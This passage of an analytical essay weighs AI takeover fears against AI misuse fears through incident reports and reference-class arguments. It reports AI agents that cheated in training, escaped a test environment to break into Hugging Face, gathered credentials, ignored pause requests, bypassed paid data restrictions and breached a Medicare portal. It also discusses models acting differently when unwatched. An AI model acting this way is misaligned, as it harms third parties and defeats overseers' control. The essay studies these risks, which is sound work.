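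These figures call for some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators didn't study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

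OpenAI's account also corrects the story that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to the break-in the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face.

### The attack as an engineering failure

The essay in Breakthrough Journal explains the attack without suggesting that the machines acted on their own motives. Models had cheated undetected during training and been rewarded for it, so they learned to cheat. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a badly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The essay compares such incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something breaks.

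*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, makes a similar argument. It attributes recent incidents less to mysterious new abilities than to flaws in oversight and engineering, which companies can reduce with better isolation and continuous monitoring.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board as early as May. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

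Belrose and Pope could reasonably claim some support here. Developers could read the agents' reasoning and stop them. OpenAI also found that running the model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That result concerns propensity as well as containment, because the model made fewer attempts.

But a hundredfold reduction doesn't remove the problem when a company runs so many agents. If 700 agents would have joined an attack before, 7 still would, and it took only one agent to start the message board. The agents' willingness to reason openly also may not last.

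The larger difficulty is that an engineering failure can produce misalignment, as in the essayists' own account of how the models learned to cheat. OpenAI also found that the model's attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training reinforced them. Pessimists had predicted something close to this, and it doesn't require volition on the model's part.

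The two readings differ over what to expect next. If the incident was an ordinary engineering failure, good engineering practice should prevent most repeats. Pessimists expect fixes to become less reliable as models get better at finding ways around them. One attack can't settle this, but a series of incidents despite much better safeguards would support the pessimists, while a long period without incidents, with very capable agents in use, would support Bloomberg's editors.

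Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and considers these actions much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. The report covers internal use as well as tests, so artificial test conditions can't explain all misbehaviour.

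### Neither misuse nor a plan for takeover

The attack on Hugging Face wasn't misuse, because it went beyond what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI did ask the agents to hack, but only particular programs inside a closed environment.

The attack doesn't look like an attempt at takeover either. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, rather cautiously. The agents' goal was a passing score. When many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

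The agents also cooperated much less well than a takeover would require. They interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause and crashed their own systems. The swarm spent days on an attack that gained it nothing because it had misunderstood how the test was scored. These failures fit Hägele and colleagues' comparison of AI failures to industrial accidents fairly well.

Yet the incident provides some of the evidence that the theoretical argument lacked. The agents' goal was only to pass an exam, but unlike the chess program Stockfish, they looked for ways around the rules and for extra computers. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later. This is the sort of subgoal that MIRI says nearly any goal would encourage.

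This behaviour contradicts the weaker forms of the selective view, which hold that AI systems never do serious harm unless a person tells them to, or that an AI without malice is harmless. A defender can still argue that agents cheating on a test are very different from agents conquering the world.

### The same standard for plagues and takeovers

Neither an AI takeover nor a plague designed with AI has happened, so the lack of precedent can't justify dismissing only one of them. But there have been smaller incidents of both misalignment and misuse.

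| | What has already happened | What a catastrophe would still require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Spies had Claude do most of the work of breaking into a few organisations | An attacker who wants mass death, a pathogen that works and a way to spread it |
| Misalignment | About 700 agents broke into a company to do better in a test | Aims that outlast a single task, and success against people who are trying to stop them |

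The two cases in the middle column are alike in that agents did most of the technical work of a real attack, stole data and killed nobody. In both, the route to catastrophe involves abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Someone can still judge bioterrorism more likely, because some people are known to want mass death, while no AI system is known to want it.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was sceptical that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He says he changed his mind after thinking about delegation, and he does not claim that models have turned hostile. Organisations give authority to subordinates who know more than their superiors and can act faster. He expects organisations to give more and more authority to AI agents for the same reasons, until it may be very hard to take back.

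Fukuyama's argument is more about agents' opportunity to do harm than their propensity to do it. Today's models have done little harm partly because people haven't yet trusted them with much, so their record is less reassuring than it seems. The argument doesn't show that agents would abuse their authority.

### What today's models can show about more capable ones

If an agent completes a million tasks without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its disaster rate is below about three per million tasks. This bound is useful to a company that plans to give the same agent more of the same work. It applies only if the agent and its tasks stay similar, so it wouldn't cover an agent that had gained new abilities or been put in charge of a power grid.

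The rule also fails for a system that behaves well because it would have no chance of succeeding if it misbehaved. A bank manager can't learn much from a clerk's long record of honesty if the clerk has never been alone with the money. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its August assessment, where it lists as limitations that models' abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than its staff believe.

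Some of the reassurance from current models' behaviour disappears as models improve. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model couldn't undermine its own safety tests, partly because it had limited reliability on complex tasks. That argument was sensible for that model, but it becomes weaker as later models become more reliable.

A model that behaves better can still be more dangerous. *Claude Mythos*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Anthropic's view that its best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous. People give a more capable model harder work and watch it less. If it misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater.

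Bad behaviour in a current model proves that training can produce it, but pessimists can't infer from this that training will produce it in later models. OpenAI knows much more about this failure than it did in June, and it says it is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It would be odd to count every incident as evidence of growing danger but ignore the repairs that follow.

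It is hard to tell whether the repairs have worked, though. OpenAI's next agents may stop at an impossible task because they have learned to respect the company's limits, or because they have learned that its monitors catch agents that exceed those limits. The two kinds of agent would behave differently only when they had good reason to think nobody was watching, so developers will have to create convincing situations of that kind or learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

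## Whether history supports fearing people more than machines

Tests of current models don't settle whether more capable systems would do serious harm without being told to, so defenders of the selective view often turn to history. Terrorists have gassed commuters, tyrants have starved whole provinces and companies have kept selling products they knew were deadly, but no machine has ever seized power. Defenders argue that it therefore makes sense to fear what people will do with AI but not what AI will do by itself.

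This argument relies on a reference class, the set of past cases from which someone estimates how often a new kind of event will happen. An insurer uses one when it sets a young driver's premium by looking at other young drivers' accidents. No machine has ever seized power, but the significance of that record depends on which machines count as having had the chance. If looms, calculators and chess programs count, there have been a great many chances and no seizures. If only machines that could plausibly have succeeded count, there have been no chances, so the record provides no evidence about what a capable machine would do.

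In September 2026, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said he would worry more about a virus that escapes a laboratory and kills millions than about an AI that does the same. Broad and Metz (2026) quote him as saying "it is no contest" in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*.

Some viruses have escaped from laboratories and some have killed millions, though nobody has established that any one virus did both. That is still a worse record than AI's. But an escaped virus is an accident, not misuse, because nobody directs it, so the example supports fearing biological accidents more than it supports fearing people. Etzioni also said of the danger from AI that "we are very far away". This is a judgement about capability, and someone who thought dangerous AI was close could accept what he implies about the history of viruses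 and still disagree with him.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". People fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. Perhaps they overrate the risk from AI in the same way. But Hammitt can use crash statistics to show that people are wrong about flying, and nobody has such statistics on superintelligence. His remark also suggests that people may be too relaxed about familiar dangers such as dictators, which would also support the selective view.

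### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker has defended the historical reply for longer than most, and in autumn 2026 he and Scott Alexander argued about it in public. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker declined in a letter in Quillette on 26 September because such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said that any bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on an audience's vote. He apologised for any offence but stood by his arguments. Alexander replied that he had never meant the debate as a way of seeking truth, and that he had issued the challenge because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He then responded to Pinker's arguments.

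Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity because, he argues, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

According to ITHome, Pinker also thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase readers quote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Like Yann LeCun, he attributes that urge to human evolution, not to intelligence.

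Steven Pinker finds the paperclip thought experiment especially silly because it assumes a system that madly pursues one goal. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, and that such scenarios require people to be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

Alexander answers the point about intelligence mainly with Pinker's own record. Around the time of GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker already doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that language models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did it easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models then couldn't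 tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

Alexander then argues that intelligence can be measured in animals and AI as well as humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and says that an animal's general ability may depend on little more than its number of neurons. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. The models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

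Hanania, a writer who corresponded with Pinker about AI, suggested that arguments over *g* led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence covering all species and machines. The animal studies and the figure of 80% are a decent answer to this, because they are measurements and not just a habit of speech. But they aren't enough to support Alexander's argument. Developers have mostly improved models by making everything bigger at once, so it isn't surprising that the scores rise together. The tests also leave out abilities that people haven't thought to test, such as running a country against the will of its inhabitants.

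His last point about capability doesn't depend on *g*. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a compelling reason for it to level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability. He agrees that an AI system can be superhuman at many things and poor at others, but if it keeps improving, he expects it to overtake people even at the things it does worst.

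That puts the burden of proof on anyone who is sure that progress will stop in time. But not knowing where progress will stop isn't evidence that it will stop at a high level, and most of this argument doesn't refute Pinker's remark about observation and experiment. A very intelligent system studying how a new virus spreads would still have to wait for infected animals to fall ill, unless it could simulate them well. The wait would slow down a takeover, but it would slow down a terrorist using the same system just as much, so it gives no reason to fear only the terrorist.

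Pessimists generally say that Pinker has misunderstood their argument about domination. One reader of Pinker's debate with Aaronson, who counts two of Pinker's books among his favourites, was saddened that Pinker had argued about AI for years without seeming to know about instrumental convergence. That thesis doesn't depend on AI having an urge to rule. Pinker could still ask why a system sensible enough to weigh its goals would seize vast resources for a dull task.

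According to ITHome, Pinker had admitted by 2026 that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. He thought it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned of the risks. The admission weakens his 2018 argument, which assumed that people would be too sensible to hand over control without proper tests.

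Pinker returned to the subject in November with a long essay that opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. An AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, brings them cures and enormous wealth, and then kills nearly all of them with a dozen biological weapons. Pinker uses Alexander's own taunt, "Really? Really?", as a heading. The scene is hard to believe in detail, as detailed predictions usually are, but a reader who finds its drones and chemical trigger absurd has learned little about the chance of a takeover by some other route. Pinker also takes seriously the risk that terrorists will release an engineered disease, which is the central act in the scene.

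### What Pinker's worry about agents concedes

The dangers that Pinker accepts include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. The first two fit easily into a history of human wickedness, but the third doesn't seem to.

He probably means that an agent could do damage nobody ordered, though he may mean that criminals could take over badly protected agents, which would be misuse again. If he means the first, he accepts that AI systems have some tendency to do harm unasked, which is the premise missing from the argument that starts with misuse. He then can't say that history gives no reason at all to worry about machines.

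He could reply that a car without brakes is also dangerous, even though nobody thinks it has ambitions. That comparison fits an agent that deletes the wrong files, but it fits less well for agents that, unlike a car, look for a way around whatever is stopping them, as OpenAI's did in July.

The concession is still limited, because someone can believe both that unconstrained agents will do damage and that constraints will hold. Pinker's remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He and the pessimists therefore disagree about whether these constraints will keep working as agents become more capable. The history of machines can't settle that, because past machines never needed such constraints.

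Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judges the exchange in Rand's voice and finds that both men consider AI dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban, and that they disagree only about what sort of thing AI is. This is mostly right, but it understates their disagreement. Alexander gave a 20% chance of extinction in June and wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker dismisses such probabilities as "moods with decimal points" and thinks talk of doom doesn't help with the dangers he accepts.

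### Why there is no correct reference class

The philosopher Alan Hájek explains the general difficulty in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). Any event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can depend on which class is used. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, Madeira would probably harm him based on the first statistic and probably help him based on the second.

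Narrowing the class until it fits Smith exactly doesn't avoid this, because the class then contains only Smith, and there are no statistics on him. Philosophers used to treat the problem as a defect of the theory that defines probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that every theory of probability that gives real guidance has some version of it. He proposes that all probability is conditional. There is one probability of recovery given that someone is English and another given that he is consumptive, but there is no unconditional probability of recovery. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle whether Smith should book his passage.

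A simple formula makes the same difficulty visible for AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its chance of happening in the next trial is:

P(next) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

No machine has seized power, so *s* is 0 and everything depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Chance in the next one |
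| --- | --- | --- |
| The invention of a new technology | Say 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A year since the first electronic computers | About 80 | 1.2% |
| A year in which people have widely used AI agents | About 2 | 25% |

None of these numbers is credible. Laplace's formula assumes that the trials are alike and that every frequency was equally likely before the first one, and it leaves out everything else people know about computers. But all three rows describe the same record, in which the event has never happened, and their results differ by a factor of 2,500. That record gives no probability until someone specifies how many times the event could have happened.

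Some classes are still more useful than others. Smith can learn more about his chances of recovery from Englishmen who share his lung illness than from those who share his surname, because the illness affects recovery. The members of a useful class share the features that cause the outcome. The two sides disagree about which features those are for AI.

### Technologies and prophecies

People who aren't worried about AI usually compare it to earlier technologies. Steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, until engineers understood them better and inspectors enforced standards. Electricity, cars and aircraft followed a roughly similar course. If AI follows it too, it will do real harm, people will learn from it, and humanity will carry on. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains that people who warn about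 AI ignore the history of technology and pile one dubious assumption on another.

*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker, argues that a lack of precedent carries little weight when a technology is new. That goes too far, since most new technologies haven't threatened the species, which is surely some evidence about the next one. But the record can fail to predict a sharp change. No single bomb had ever destroyed a city before August 1945, when two did. The boilers are also a poor guide to AI in two respects. Engineers could learn from many explosions because each left plenty of engineers alive, which an AI catastrophe might not. And an AI system, unlike a boiler, might behave better when it is being inspected.

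Failed predictions of doom are another class that favours the sceptics. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but they didn't. Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027, which *AI 2027* had called its single most likely year, was only about six weeks away. The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so a quiet 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable but wouldn't refute the scenario.

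The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weak evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The record on smaller disasters is more informative, and it is mixed. Experts warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and in 2005 one did. Other predictions failed partly because people acted on them, as when programmers spent years repairing the computer faults feared at the start of 2000.

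Zack Korman, a computer security entrepreneur who was at Oxford when many of these ideas took shape, also criticises the source of the fear. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) applies this criticism to an OpenAI agent that broke into an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. He considers the danger mundane and thinks the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god.

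He may be right about the psychology. However, before any agents existed, some people predicted that agents would break rules. Events could have refuted that prediction, so it is a little unfair to fault those people for making it early. Sceptics also have a poor record. If failed predictions of doom are a reason to doubt the next one, then Pinker's failed predictions about what language models would never do are a reason to doubt the next prediction of that kind.

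### Conquerors and disloyal servants

Pessimists prefer to compare AI with more capable groups that displaced weaker ones. Neanderthals died out some 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, and European settlers took most of the Americas. Noah Smith himself uses the example of the Americas. If these are the right comparisons, a less capable group has little reason to expect good treatment.

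The conquests are useful evidence about what a large advantage makes possible, but Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards, won with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs. This gives the pessimists some support, because an AI system could look for human allies too. But the conquerors already wanted land and gold before they arrived, and the two sides are arguing about whether an AI would want to take over at all. The Aztecs also had no say in how the Spanish were brought up, while developers choose everything that a model learns from.

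Sceptics seldom discuss a closer comparison, with servants and generals who turned on their masters. The sultans of Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them to be loyal soldiers, known as Mamluks, who seized the country in 1250. Chile's president, Salvador Allende, made Augusto Pinochet head of the army in August 1973, and Pinochet overthrew him less than three weeks later. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful.

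These cases resemble the feared takeover in ways that the conquests don't, because the rulers chose the people who betrayed them, believed them to be loyal and gave them the weapons. The cases suggest that careful selection and years of good service don't fully guarantee loyalty, particularly once the servant controls most of the armed force.

The analogy between military coups and AI takeover breaks down over motives. Pinochet and the Mamluks had human ambitions and grievances, and nobody could inspect their minds or undo their training. A list of coups also omits the far larger number of generals who retired without attempting one. Still, people who cite the long record of tyrants to show that humans are the danger overlook part of what that record shows. Pinochet belongs in it, but his case is equally evidence that trusted agents can turn on whoever armed them.

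### Drawing every class to the same width

Someone who rejects the risk of AI takeover because it has no precedent has to ask whether the AI risks they accept have one. If each type of risk is defined narrowly, none of them does.

| Risk | Narrow class | Broad class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | Pandemics that someone designed and released on purpose: none known | Attempts to kill people with germs or poison: many, mostly with few deaths |
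| AI-enabled coup | Coups in which machines replaced the soldiers: none | Coups of every kind: hundreds |
| AI takeover | Machines that seized a country: none | Subordinates who turned on their masters: many |

It is a double standard to accept risks from people, such as an engineered pandemic, despite the lack of precedent, but reject the risk of an AI takeover because it has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened so far, gives similar results for both. Biologists learned to splice genes in 1973, and 53 years without an engineered pandemic imply a 1.8% chance of one in the next year. The same calculation gives a 1.2% chance of a takeover after 80 years of computers.

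Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) show how far people already go beyond the record when they worry about disease. He put the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 10,000. For engineered pandemics, his figure was one in 30, about 300 times higher. The long history of plagues can't supply that difference. It comes from reasoning about what biologists will be able to do and who might want to do it, and anyone who accepts such reasoning about viruses can't rule it out for AI. (Ord gave AI one in ten, though accepting his method doesn't oblige anyone to accept that number.)

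The rows still differ in the kind of attacker they involve. The attacker behind an engineered plague would be the same kind of person who carried out past poisonings, with a better weapon, but an AI takeover would replace a human like Pinochet with something that has never had a human's motives. History shows that some people want mass death and many want power, so people who hold the selective view have a fair reason to rate propensity higher for humans than for machines.

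History supports a difference in degree between the two fears, and even that claim needs care. Broad and Metz point out that hostile states have long been suspected of keeping anthrax but haven't attacked their enemies with it, because they fear retaliation. Most people who could have killed millions have held back. If AI gives that ability to many more people, including some whom nobody can deter, the restraint of a few governments will be little help in predicting what they do, and the broad class of small, clumsy attacks may not be much more help.

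The argument from history is even weaker for coups. Past coups have depended largely on whether soldiers agreed to take part, so they are a poor guide to a coup in which machines replace soldiers.

Newport similarly applies the record of reckless companies to AI laboratories. He thinks the leading ones are so committed to superintelligence that they can't reform themselves, and he wants outsiders to intervene. Companies do have a long history of recklessness, but a reckless company does harm through what it makes. If it makes agents, we can't tell from its history what the agents will do.

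The incidents of 2026 may be the first examples of a better comparison class, AI agents that did serious damage nobody had asked for. Korman would classify them as failures of computer security, while a pessimist would classify them as early misalignment, and there are too few cases to tell which is right. Pinker told Alexander that he would rather see bets on verifiable predictions than on applause. Such bets could start with the number of these incidents over the next two years, and the number at companies that had taken the precautions Pinker recommends.
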